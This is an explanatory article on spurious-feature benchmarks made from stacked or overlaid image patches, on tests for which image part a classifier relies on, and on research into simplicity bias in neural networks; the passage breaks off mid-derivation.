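# Spurious-feature benchmarks built from concatenated image patches, and the role of feature simplicity

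## What is a spurious-feature benchmark made from image patches?

A spurious-feature benchmark is a set of images used to find out which part of an image a trained classifier relies on. Its designer adds a feature to the images that predicts the correct answer during training but not during testing. In the best-known examples, this feature is a whole second picture. A neural network might train on thousands of images that each show a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Once it classifies them all correctly, it may have learned what cars and trucks look like, or it may have learned to tell the digits apart and ignore the photographs. Testing it on images where the digit no longer predicts the correct answer shows which it relies on.

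### Classifiers, features and shortcuts

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of an image and outputs a label, such as "car" or "truck". A neural network computes the label using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training goes through a set of labelled images many times, adjusting the weights slightly at each step so that the outputs match the labels more often. This procedure doesn't specify how to get from pixels to label, so the network can use any pattern in the pixels that correlates with the label.

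Engineers check the result by measuring accuracy, the share of images the network labels correctly, on a test set that was not used in training. They usually make this set by shuffling a single pool of images and holding some back. This can reveal that a network has merely memorised its training images, but not that it has learned an accidental pattern in the pool, because the held-back images contain the same pattern. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of decision rule a shortcut, meaning that it does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change.

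In one toy example, a small network has to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing when location no longer predicted the shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked in training, since the moons were smaller. Shape, location and size all fitted the training images, so the experimenters had to decide that shape was the intended feature.

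The core feature is the part of the image that the experimenter wants the network to use, and it predicts the label in training and in testing alike. A spurious feature predicts the label in training only. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, put the difference into probabilities. Write X for the image, y for the label and s for the spurious feature. Then

$$P_{\text{train}}(X, y, s) = P(X \mid s, y)\, P_{\text{train}}(s \mid y)\, P(y)$$

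$$P_{\text{test}}(X, y, s) = P(X \mid s, y)\, P_{\text{test}}(s)\, P(y)$$

Only the middle of the three factors differs between the two lines. Each label is as common in testing as in training, and a given label with a given spurious feature yields the same kind of image. In the stacked pictures, the designer chooses the digit based on the vehicle for training, but independently of the vehicle for testing.

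Ordinary photographs contain many spurious features. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of cows, which a network may recognise by the grass they usually stand on. But nobody knows exactly how often grass accompanies cows in a large photo collection, or which pixels count as grass. When designers plant the spurious feature themselves, they know how often it accompanies the class and which pixels it occupies.

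### The source datasets

The parts come from a few small, public image collections:

- MNIST holds greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- Fashion-MNIST has the same format and the same counts but shows clothing. It is a harder task: according to Dive into Deep Learning's *Image Classification Data*, a simple linear classifier gets about 83% of it right, and convolutional networks (the standard design for images) pass 90%.
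- Kuzushiji-MNIST shows ten classes of Japanese hiragana characters, also at 28 by 28 pixels.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) consists of colour photographs of the digits on house fronts.
- CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels.

### MNIST-CIFAR and the Dominoes

The car with the 0 on top comes from MNIST-CIFAR, a dataset introduced in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020).

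1. They take the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST, and the automobiles and trucks from CIFAR-10.
2. They give each of two labels a fixed pair. One label always gets a 0 with an automobile, and the other always gets a 1 with a truck.
3. The digit is smaller than the photograph and has no colour. They pad it with black pixels to 32 by 32, then copy its single grey channel three times to match the photograph's red, green and blue.
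4. They stack the digit on the photograph. The result is 64 pixels high and 32 wide with three channels, or 6,144 numbers per image.
5. They make 50,000 such images for training and 10,000 for testing.

Two classes of CIFAR-10 contain only 10,000 training photographs in total, so a training set of 50,000 images must use each photograph about five times on average. *For Better or For Worse?* (2024) confirms the 10,000 figure with its two-class version. Shah and colleagues also made one version with the digits 1 and 4 and another with airplanes and ships. In all three versions, the networks they trained used the digit and ignored the photograph.

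Later researchers call datasets of two stacked blocks Dominoes. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, built three of them. The top half, the spurious part, is always an MNIST 0 or 1. The bottom half, the core part, shows a handwritten 7 or 9 in one dataset, a coat or dress from Fashion-MNIST in another, and a car or truck from CIFAR-10 in the third. The bottom half matches the label in every image, while the digit on top matches it in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images, a share known as the correlation strength. Below 100%, the training set contains some conflict images, in which the two halves correspond to different labels. They also set aside a fifth of the training data as a validation set and balanced it, along with the test set, so that every combination of top and bottom is equally common.

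The construction varies between papers. *HSFM* (2026) places the digit below the photograph. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) extends the pairing to all ten digits and all ten CIFAR-10 classes. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) tiles four blocks into one image, one each from MNIST, SVHN, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and all four predict the label in training. The dataset's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Collages dataset*, lists 51,200 training collages and four test sets of 10,240, each with only one block that still predicts the label. Teney and colleagues convert the images to greyscale so that colour can't help identify the vehicle.

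### Joined, overlaid or at the edge

Joining two image blocks leaves both pictures intact, so an experimenter can swap one half without changing any pixel of the other. If the network's prediction then changes, the swap caused it. The drawback is that no camera would produce the combined image.

A second construction lays a small patch over the image, which keeps its original size but loses the pixels underneath. In *FL Games* (2022), the patch is a black square of 5 by 5 pixels on CIFAR-10 photographs, covering 25 of their 1,024 pixels. Only its position varies, between the top left and the top right, and this position correlates with the label. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) describes a white square of 4 by 4 pixels placed in a different position for each class. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) instead varies the colour of a patch of 2 by 2 pixels that stays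 in the top left corner of MNIST images, with red on a 0 and green on a 1 or 2.

How much the lost pixels matter depends on what they showed. The corner of an MNIST image is nearly always black, so a patch there removes almost no information. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) sets a line of pixels through the middle of CIFAR-10 photographs to zero, then adds a coloured line there as the planted feature. The object is usually in the middle, so comparing the image with and without the line mixes the effect of adding the line with the effect of removing part of the object.

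The third construction uses a strip or border at the edge of the image. Its position is fixed and only its colour or pattern varies, so its location does not reveal the class. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, assign each CIFAR-10 class its own border colour. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write a pattern of on and off pixels into the rightmost column of an MNIST digit. The strip or border still overwrites pixels, but only at the margin, where the object seldom reaches. A single column covers little of the image, but a border can cover much more. In the small photographs of *Seeing Why* (2026), a ring two pixels wide covers 23% of the area. That ring contained an accidental shortcut. The top row of the leopard photographs had a mean brightness of 54, compared with 92 one row lower,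 and a classifier had come to rely on the edge to recognise leopards.

### What a designer can vary

Researchers vary correlation strength more freely than any other setting. Truong and Truong use 50%, 80%, 95% and 100%. How much information a given percentage carries depends on the number of classes. A digit that matches the label half the time carries no information when there are two classes. With ten classes and ten border colours, 50% is a strong clue, because the matching colour is nine times as common as any other if the remaining images are spread evenly over the nine wrong colours. The planted part can also belong to only one class. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses a set of dogs, ships and automobiles, places a patch on 0%, 5%, 85% or 95% of the dog photographs, and tests how the network classifies a ship with the patch on it.

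The core part does not have to predict the label perfectly either. *FL Games* flips a quarter of the labels at random, so even a model that classifies every photograph correctly matches the label only 75% of the time. A designer can then make the planted patch predict the label better than the photograph does.

Difficulty is easiest to change with joined blocks, because the designer can draw them from different collections. Murali and colleagues rank five collections from easiest to hardest as MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, Kuzushiji-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, by how many network layers each one needs. They then place an easy block, and separately a hard block, above the same core picture. The designer chooses which part is spurious, so in one of their datasets the MNIST digit is the core part and the CIFAR-10 photograph above it is the spurious part.

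These benchmarks can also vary position, pattern and brightness. Teney and colleagues offer their collages with the blocks in a fixed order or shuffled, and the shuffled version tests whether a method depends on knowing where each block is. The strip that Marty and colleagues use comes from a bank of random patterns. The pattern indicates which of several sources an image came from, and so how the digit's colour relates to the label in that source. With a larger bank, a network has to memorise more patterns before the strip is useful. Double MNIST, from the same paper as the ten-class pairing, varies brightness by setting two digits side by side and making the right-hand one brighter. The digits are equally hard to recognise, so brightness is the main difference between them. Experiments are needed to find out how position and pattern affect which feature a network relies on, and the results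 are not always obvious.

### The four groups

Two labels and two values of the spurious feature divide the images into four groups. Suppose a training set has 5,000 cars and 5,000 trucks, and 95% of the cars have a 0 on top while 95% of the trucks have a 1. The four groups are then 4,750 cars with a 0, 250 cars with a 1, 4,750 trucks with a 1, and 250 trucks with a 0.

| | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|
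| Digit 0 | 4,750 | 250 |
| Digit 1 | 250 | 4,750 |

A network that uses only the digit classifies 9,500 of these images correctly, while one that uses only the photograph classifies all 10,000 correctly. Only the 500 conflict images in the training data favor the photograph rule over the digit rule, and there would be just 100 of them if the digit matched the label 99% of the time. The difference between the two rules is much larger on a balanced test set, where all four groups are the same size. There the photograph rule still gets every image right, but the digit rule gets only half right, and all of its mistakes are in the two conflict groups.

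Real datasets have the same structure, with less even numbers. The Dominoes training set in *HSFM* has 3,592 cars with a 0 and 398 with a 1, a correlation of about 90% among the cars. Waterbirds, a widely used benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, has groups of 3,498, 184, 56 and 1,057 images, according to Kirichenko and colleagues. Its conflict images make up 5% of the total, as in the worked example, but one of the two conflict groups has only 56 images.

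At 100% correlation, the two cells of 250 are empty, and the digit rule and the photograph rule both score 10,000 out of 10,000. Two other rules also score perfectly, because the training set contains only 0s with cars and 1s with trucks, so a rule can give either label to a 0 with a truck or a 1 with a car. One predicts "truck" when the image contains a 1 or a truck, and the other only when it contains both. More images of the same kind would not distinguish these four rules, and neither would a test set held back from the same pool, because all of those images would fall in the two cells that already contain images.

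In Shah and colleagues' MNIST-CIFAR, both parts of each image predict the training labels equally well. The same images and labels could just as well be used to teach a network to tell a 0 from a 1. Teney and colleagues call such a task underspecified because the training data don't favor either part. Any preference the trained network shows must therefore come from its design or the way it was trained.

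## How can one tell which part of the image a network used?

The basic method is to change one part of the image, keep the rest fixed, and check whether the network's predictions change. Researchers differ over what to replace that part with and what to measure afterwards. These choices matter because two networks can use the image differently and still get identical results on most of the tests.

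### Swapping one part

To measure randomised accuracy on the stacked digits and vehicles, an experimenter replaces the digit in each test image with the digit from another image picked at random, keeps the original label, and counts how often the network still gives that label. In the notation of Shah and colleagues, S is the part to randomise and Sᶜ is everything else. The randomised accuracy of a classifier f is then

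$$\text{Acc}_S(f) = P\big(f(\tilde{x}^{S}, x^{S^c}) = y\big)$$

Here x is a test image with label y, and x̃ is a second image, picked without regard to the label, whose digit replaces the one in x. The new digit looks like those in the training set but carries no information about the label. A network that relies on the digit alone falls to 50% accuracy, because half of the new digits match the old label by chance. With ten equally common classes, it would fall to 10%. The experimenter then randomises the photographs instead. If accuracy doesn't change, the network wasn't using the photographs to choose its answers.

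Permutation importance uses the same operation but reports the drop in accuracy. Marty and colleagues shuffle one feature across the test set and subtract the new accuracy from the old. They do this for the digit's shape, its colour and the strip at the edge, with networks trained on more and more images. They say that the network has switched features at the training-set size where the drop for one feature overtakes the drop for another. Their networks changed over gradually, so a network trained on close to that many images uses some of both.

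These losses need not add up to the loss from randomising every block at once. Suppose a network adds up three parts, each worth +1 or −1, and all three agree with the label. If any one part is shuffled, the other two still outweigh it. Accuracy therefore stays at 100% and every part gets an importance of zero, although the network uses nothing else. An image of four predictive blocks could produce this result, so it makes sense to randomise blocks in groups as well as one at a time.

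*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) raises a different objection. When two features are strongly correlated, shuffling one of them creates combinations far from anything in the training data, so the measured importance depends on how the model extrapolates. This problem fully applies to a dataset with 100% correlation, where half of the randomised images show a pair that never occurred in training. How a network handles a 0 above a truck may not fully show how it classified a 0 above a car. Still, someone worried about shortcuts wants to know how the network handles unfamiliar pairs.

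### Conflict images and the worst group

A test on conflict images uses only the mismatched pairs, with the label following the core part. For two classes, it is more sensitive than randomising the spurious part. Randomising produces half matching and half conflicting images, so a network that gets every matching image right and every conflicting image wrong scores 50%, compared with 0% on the conflict test.

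Worst-group accuracy is a network's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and spurious feature. An overall average can hide a failure in a small group. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks with a mean accuracy of 98.1% but a worst-group accuracy of 74.9%.

A low worst-group score is not enough to identify the rule a network uses. A network that looks only at the digit gets 0% on its worst group, but so does one that answers "truck" whenever the image contains a 1 or a truck, because it gets every car with a 1 wrong. The second network uses both parts of the image and gets every truck with a 0 right. Its accuracy over the two conflict groups together is 50%, compared with 0% for the digit-only network, so it helps to report both groups.

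Conflict tests also have a history outside planted patches. The best-known one combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, for example a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the usual score, which it calls shape bias, as

$$\frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

where n_s counts the answers that match the shape and n_t those that match the texture. Answers that match neither drop out. A network could misread nearly all of the 1,280 test images and still have a shape bias of 100%.

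Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that such a test forces a choice between cues. A network may follow one cue because it is more conspicuous, yet rely heavily on the other in ordinary images. They add that the texture in these images fills the background as well as the object, so it covers more area than the shape. Concatenated patches avoid this second problem because each patch has its own area, whose size the designer sets. The first problem remains, because the network's answer to a conflict image can still match only one cue.

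### Ignored or outvoted?

A small example shows how much these tests can miss. Each image consists of two numbers, s for the spurious part and c for the core part. Each number is +1 or −1, and in training both equal the label. Network A computes the score 5s, network B computes 5s + c, and each answers with the sign of its score. Only B uses c, but c can never change B's answer as long as s is present.

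| Test | Network A: 5s | Network B: 5s + c |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 100% | 100% |
| c randomised | 100% | 100% |
| s randomised | 50% | 50% |
| Conflict images | 0% | 0% |
| s blanked to zero | 50%, by guessing | 100% |
| Scores after randomising c | still 5 or −5 | 6 or −6 becomes 6, 4, −4 or −6 |
| AUC after randomising s | 0.5 | about 0.8 |

On a conflict image with c = +1 and s = −1, A's score is −5 and B's is −4, so both are wrong. While s is present, accuracy can't distinguish a part the network ignored from a part whose effect was outweighed. Permutation importance can't either, because it is the difference between two of these accuracies.

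This is why Shah and colleagues also compared the networks' scores, called logits. They reasoned that randomising the photographs might bring the scores of the two classes closer together even if no answer changed, as happens in network B, where some scores shrink from 6 to 4. In their own networks, the scores before and after randomisation essentially overlapped, as they would for network A.

They also computed an AUC, in their case the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends only on how the scores rank the images. The curve plots precision against recall as a cut-off moves down the ranked list. Precision is the share of images above the cut-off that belong to the positive class, and recall is the share of that class above the cut-off. A perfect ranking gives an area of 1, and a random ranking of two equally common classes gives 0.5.

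Randomising c leaves the AUC at 1 for both networks, because B's lowest-scoring positives, at 4, still rank above its highest-scoring negatives, at −4. Randomising s separates the networks, because A's scores become unrelated to the label but B's do not. B's possible scores are then 6 for a positive image, 4 for a negative, −4 for a positive and −6 for a negative, so the positives still rank a little higher than they would by chance.

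Shah and colleagues therefore set a fairly demanding standard. They say a network relies exclusively on one part only if randomising that part reduces accuracy and AUC to 0.5 and merely reshuffles the scores among the images. They call it invariant to the other part only if randomising that part leaves all three measures unchanged.

Even so, "essentially identical" is a matter of degree. In a network that computed 5s + 0.05c, randomising c would change no score by more than 2%. Scores also vary between real digits. If one handwritten 0 scores 4.7 and another 5.3, a contribution of 0.05 is hard to detect within that spread and barely affects the ranking. Yet if s were removed, c would determine every answer.

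### What counts as blank

Core-only accuracy is meant to show which part of the image a network used. Kirichenko and colleagues measure it by replacing the top half of each Dominoes image with black and testing the network on the result. For comparison, they train and test another network on images altered in the same way, to see how well the bottom half can be classified on its own.

Results on Waterbirds also suggest that the 5s + c description fits at least one real case. The score for a whole image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird without its background and the background without the bird.

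Kirichenko and colleagues point out that a handwritten 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so an empty top half looks more like a 1. Blacking out the top half can therefore add evidence for a 1 instead of just removing the digit. Let s be +1 for the digit 0 and −1 for the digit 1, and suppose that the blank has the same effect as s = −0.5. Network B's score is then −2.5 + c, which is negative whatever c is, so B gives the same answer for every image and gets 50% accuracy, as A does. For c to decide the answer, the blank has to act like a value of s between −0.2 and 0.2.

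A low core-only accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the network ignored the core part. A high one is much stronger evidence that the network used it, because the blank is the same in every image and can't distinguish cars from trucks, so the information must have come from the photographs. The network may still use the photograph only when there is no digit, although a network that simply adds the scores from the two parts wouldn't behave that way.

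Blacking out part of an image can itself affect a network's answer. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares in images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A standard convolutional network's predictions shifted towards classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, so it seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when they blacked out the least relevant squares first.

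They see no clear justification for any of the usual ways to fill a covered area, whether with black, a random colour, noise or a blurred copy. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) reports that a network often classified a prairie grouse as a black grouse when black covered part of the image. The outline of the covered area can also reveal the class, as it does when sunglasses are covered.

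Jain and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to use a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of tiles and can leave out the unwanted ones. Its answers stayed sensible even with large parts of the image missing. The second is for convolutional networks, which need a complete grid of pixels. Retraining one on images with half of the squares blacked out reduced the problem. In a shortcut benchmark, however, this retraining could spoil the experiment, because some training images would lose their digit and the network would have to learn the photographs to classify them.

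For a network like B, one can avoid using a blank by showing it the same photograph once under a 0 and once under a 1, then averaging the two scores. The average of 5 + c and −5 + c is c, so the digit's contribution cancels out. This method relies on the assumption that the score is a sum of separate contributions from the digit and the photograph.

Removing part of an image's content may also be an unfair test of what a network uses. Burgert and colleagues smoothed away the texture of ImageNet photographs, and a standard network kept 80% of its accuracy. When they cut the photographs into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, it kept 28%. They concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) reply in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that an accuracy loss also depends on how much useful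 information the treatment destroys. They compared blurring with a milder distortion, at settings that left the classes about equally easy to tell apart. All five convolutional networks then lost more accuracy from the blur, which suggests that they rely more on texture. With joined blocks, the experimenter can remove either part completely, so this dispute need not arise.

### Looking inside the network

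Decoded accuracy measures what information the network has computed, whether or not its answers depend on that information. Kirichenko and colleagues run each image through the trained network and record the values in its last layer before the output. Without changing the network, they then train a new linear classifier to predict the core feature from these values, using a set of images in which all four groups are equally common. They report the classifier's worst-group accuracy on a test set.

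Decoding can find c even in network A, whose score does not depend on c, because c may still be among the values in its last layer with a weight of zero. Kirichenko and colleagues often found the core feature in networks that got 0% accuracy on their worst group.

Decoded accuracy should be compared with a baseline higher than chance, because layers trained on one kind of picture can be useful for another. To measure this baseline, Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on the top digit alone, without any bottom halves, and then fitted the new classifier to the complete images. The classifier reached 92.5% accuracy when the bottom half was another MNIST digit, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles. A decoded accuracy of 90% on clothing would therefore not show that a network had learned anything about clothes from its training images.

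### Heat maps

The tests so far require the experimenter to know where the planted part is, while heat maps are meant for cases where nobody knows. A saliency map shows how strongly the score would respond to a small change in each pixel. Grad-CAM, a common alternative, uses a late layer of the network and gives a coarser map. For planted patches, one can check whether the map's highest point falls on the patch. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) instead averages the saliency within each region of an image and compares regions across many images. This detected shortcuts that occurred in only a small fraction of the images.

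Researchers disagree about what saliency and Grad-CAM maps reveal when the patch is missing from the test image. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network that had learned to treat a white square in the corner as the sign of an automobile. It classified 98.0% of marked test images correctly, and 63.0% of clean ones, which had no square. The saliency map peaked at the corner on 96% of marked images and 56% of clean ones. Grad-CAM peaked there on 100% of marked images and 92% of clean ones.

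*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* gives a contrary example. A network that had learned to recognise sheep by a red square mistook a sheep without the square for a cow, and Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep. This is a single picture, while the other result is a rate, and the networks and images differ. But even the 92% is hard to interpret. The corner may really have influenced the answer, because a missing square is also evidence for a network trained to rely on one. Or the map may peak there whatever the image shows.

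*Training Feature Attribution* proposes to look for the patch in the training images instead. The method takes a test image and a training image and computes, for each, the direction in which the network's weights would have to move to reduce its error. The cosine of the angle between the two directions measures their agreement:

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}),\ \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{train}})\big)$$

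Here z is an image with its label, θ is the network's weights, and L is the error. If S is negative, training on one image makes the other harder to classify correctly. The method then computes how S would respond to a change in each pixel of the training image, which gives the heat map.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment with dogs, ships and automobiles, the patch was a coloured square in the lower right corner. The experimenters varied the share of dog photographs with a square across 17 values from 0% to 100%, and trained a small convolutional network from scratch for each value. They tested each network on ordinary photographs and on ships with the square added. They also picked five of these ships, found the ten training images that worked most strongly against the correct answer, and counted how many of the top 10% most salient pixels lay inside the square.

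As more of the training dogs carried a square, accuracy fell on both ships with a square and dogs without one. The networks soon began to classify ships with a square as dogs, but they kept recognising dogs without one until nearly every training dog had a square. The ships test whether a square is enough to produce the answer "dog". No training ship had a square, so no training example contradicted that rule. The dogs without a square test whether the network needs the square to answer "dog". While many training dogs lack a square, a network that needs one will misclassify them during training.

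The proportion of salient pixels inside the square rose along with these errors, but how high it can get depends on the size of the square. A 5-by-5-pixel square would contain about 2.4% of the salient pixels by chance. It could contain at most about a quarter of them, because the square has 25 pixels and the salient pixels, which are the top 10% of a CIFAR-10 image, number 102.

A separate check supports the method more directly. The experimenters kept only the most salient 10% of a training image's pixels, trained the network on the result for one step, and measured the error on the test image. The error fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when they kept a random 10%. The advantage was largest when they kept 20% of the pixels, then shrank as they kept more, and was no longer clear at 70%.

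### Which claim each test can support

| Test and result | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls to chance when the spurious part is randomised | The answers depend on the spurious part | Whether the core part adds anything to the score |
| Accuracy stays the same when the core part is randomised | The core part doesn't decide answers while the other part is present | Whether the network ignored it or outvoted it |
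| Large permutation importance | The answers depend on this part | Whether parts with zero importance stand in for one another |
| Low accuracy on conflict images | The spurious part usually wins a disagreement | How much the losing part contributes |
| Low worst-group accuracy | The network fails on at least one combination | Which rule it follows |
| Logits stay the same when the core part is randomised | The core part has little or no effect on the score | Effects too small to notice, and unused information in earlier layers |
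| AUC stays above 0.5 when the spurious part is randomised | The core part contributes to the score | Whether it ever decides an ordinary answer |
| High core-only accuracy | The network can classify by the core part when the other is missing | Whether it does so when both are present; a low result may be due to the blank |
| Decoded accuracy above that of a network trained on the spurious part alone | The network learned something about the core part | Whether its answers depend on it |
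| Heat map concentrated on the patch | The score, or a training image's influence, is sensitive to that area | Whether changing the area would change the answer |

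## When every part predicts the label, which part does the network use, and why?

In experiments by Shah and colleagues, networks used the simplest part and ignored the others, even when the simplest part predicted the label less well. They call this tendency simplicity bias, and they call it extreme when the complex parts have no effect on the output. They first defined simplicity without reference to any trained network, because the claim would be circular if "simple" meant "whatever the network picked".

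### Counting linear pieces

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its prediction changes. Shah and colleagues consider one feature simpler than another if its boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify as accurately as that feature allows.

The definition is easiest to apply when a feature is a single number between −1 and 1. In the linear feature, negative examples lie between −1 and −0.1 and positive ones between 0.1 and 1, so one cut at zero separates them. In a k-slab feature, the examples lie in k intervals with alternating labels, and separating them takes k − 1 cuts.

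| Feature | Labels from left to right | Pieces needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | − + | 1 |
| 3-slab | + − + | 2 |
| 5-slab | − + − + − | 4 |
| 7-slab | + − + − + − + | 6 |

(Swapping plus and minus in any row changes nothing.) With cuts in the right places, a slab feature alone is enough to classify every example, so it is as informative as the linear feature. But because the slabs are symmetric about zero, the positive examples lie no further to the right on average than the negative ones, and a single cut classifies the examples poorly.

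Shah and colleagues combined such features into examples of 50 numbers. Their LMS-5 dataset has one linear feature and 49 5-slab features, and their MS-(5,7) dataset has one 5-slab feature and 49 7-slab features. Each feature alone predicts the label perfectly. They then applied a random rotation to the data so that a network could not get a feature from a single input number.

Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks trained on both datasets relied on the simplest feature. Randomising that feature lowered the AUC to about 0.5, which is chance, while randomising all 49 of the other features at once left it at 1.00. In the fully connected networks examined, randomising the other features also barely changed the output scores. In MS-(5,7), the networks relied on a 5-slab feature, the same kind they had ignored in LMS-5. The networks therefore used a feature because it was simpler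 than the others, and it didn't need to be linear.

A fully connected network with a single layer of 2,000 units still relied on the one linear feature even when there were 249 complex ones beside it. This is odd because a classifier that averaged all d features would be more robust. It would leave a distance on the order of √d between the examples and its boundary, so a small change to the input could not flip its answer. The networks were large enough to represent such a classifier. They could also learn the slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy when the linear feature was removed, with no more training examples than before.

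Shah and colleagues tried four activation functions (the non-linear step inside each unit), three optimisers, dropout, weight decay, and initial weights up to ten times larger or smaller. None of these changed the outcome, but starting from a network that had already learned the slabs did. They mixed the weights of such a network with random weights, then trained the mixture on data that included a linear feature. When the slab network made up less than half of the mixture, the trained network relied on the linear feature alone. With a larger share, it still relied partly on the slabs. Even a network that started entirely from the slab solution came to use the linear feature as well, although this offered little improvement.

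### Digits above photographs

On MNIST-CIFAR, Shah and colleagues trained four standard convolutional networks: MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. Across the three pairings of digits and vehicles, randomising the digit lowered the AUC to between 0.50 and 0.54, while randomising the photograph left it at 1.00 in every case. The photographs were still highly predictive, as GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

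For a second kind of evidence, Shah and colleagues attacked the trained networks by looking for one small change that would spoil a network's answers when added to every image. For DenseNet121, 99.3% of the change they found was on the pixels of the digit. If the photograph had contributed much to the score, an efficient attack would have changed it more.

### When the simple feature is sometimes wrong

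Using the simpler of two perfect predictors seems reasonable, so Shah and colleagues made the simple feature less predictive than the others. For 10% of the examples, they drew the linear feature at random from the gap between −0.1 and 0.1, where it is unrelated to the label. Guessing gets half of those right, so a classifier that uses only the linear feature can reach at most 95% accuracy. The other 49 features were 7-slabs that predicted the label perfectly.

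Fully connected networks of six sizes, each trained with the best of 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, reached test accuracies between 94.0% and 94.9%. Randomising the noisy linear feature reduced their accuracy to chance. The same six networks got close to 100% when trained on the slabs alone, so adding the less predictive linear feature lowered their accuracy by about five percentage points.

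Training accuracy ranged from 98.4% to 99.9%, well above the 95% achievable with the linear feature alone. The networks had evidently memorised many of the ambiguous examples instead of learning a slab that would have classified them all correctly. Stronger weight decay prevented the memorising, but the networks still did not learn the slabs, and both training and test accuracy were 95%.

It is less clear whether they would have done so with more data. Shah and colleagues used 40,000 training examples. Marty and colleagues argue that a network behaves roughly like a program that compresses the labels, and learns a complex rule only if the rule shortens the encoding of the labels by more than the length of its own description. A rule that removes a 5% error rate saves more as the dataset grows, while its description stays the same length. On this account, a network with enough data should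 use the complex feature instead of the noisy linear one. But if both features predict the labels perfectly, the complex one saves nothing at any dataset size, so more data would not make the network switch.

Similar failures occur outside images. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) studies networks that learn whether an odd number of chosen bits are on. It describes work on such tasks by Peters and colleagues, who found that transformers have a simplicity bias so strong that one can construct datasets on which they fail to learn from noisy data.

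### A theorem for one hidden layer

Shah and colleagues also proved that a small network behaves this way. They simplified the data to one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and noise:

$$x_1 = y, \qquad x_2 = \frac{y+1}{2}\,\varepsilon, \qquad x_3, \dots, x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

The label y is +1 or −1, and ε is +1 or −1 at random. So x₂ is 0 for every negative example, and either 1 or −1 for a positive one. Both x₁ and x₂ determine the label completely. The network has k hidden units:

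$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j \max\Big(0, \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_{ij} x_i\Big), \qquad v_j = \pm\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

Training adjusts the weights w and leaves the outer weights v fixed. It uses gradient descent on the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yf(x)), which stops pushing on an example once yf(x) reaches 1. After a constant number of steps, with high probability, the test error is close to zero and

$$|w_{1j}| \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt{k}}, \qquad |w_{2j}| = O\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dk}\,\log d}\right)$$

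The weight on the linear feature is larger than the weight on the slab by a factor of roughly √d, up to logarithmic terms, where d is the input dimension. The proof requires tiny random starting weights, at least on the order of d² training examples, a fairly large step size, and a d that is large compared with √k log k.

The early gradients explain why the network uses the linear feature rather than the slab. At the start of training, every example is still below the hinge, so all examples contribute equally to the weight updates. The linear feature has the same sign as the label in every example, so the contributions to its weight add up, and the weight moves by about ηv_j/2 per step, where η is the step size. For the slab feature, half of the positive examples move the weight one way and half move it the other. These contributions nearly cancel as long as the slab weight is small, so it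 stays small. The slab becomes useful to a unit only after the unit specialises in one of the two outer stretches, and nothing in the first few steps makes it do so.

The proof covers about 4/η training steps and ends while every training example is still below the hinge. It therefore doesn't rule out that the slab weight would grow later, under a loss such as cross-entropy, whose gradient never reaches zero. It also doesn't cover networks with more layers, training of the outer weights, slabs with more than three stretches, or the noisy linear feature used in the surprising experiment, and none of its quantities relate to images.

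### Two inputs and one gradient step

Unlike a perfectly balanced slab, a photograph of a truck usually gives a network some gradient from the first step, and so does the digit above it. What happens next depends on which gradient is larger, and a linear model with two inputs is enough to show how.

Let y be the label and a the value of the spurious feature, both +1 or −1, and let a agree with y with probability p. The input is the pair (b_c y, b_s a), where b_c and b_s are the strengths of the core and spurious parts. The model's score is

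$$f = w_c b_c y + w_s b_s a$$

and training minimises the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yf)). With both weights at zero, every example pushes equally hard. The push on each weight is then proportional to the average product of its input and the label. For the core weight this is b_c. For the spurious weight it is b_s times the average of ya, which is p − (1 − p). So the first gradients, apart from a common factor of one half, are

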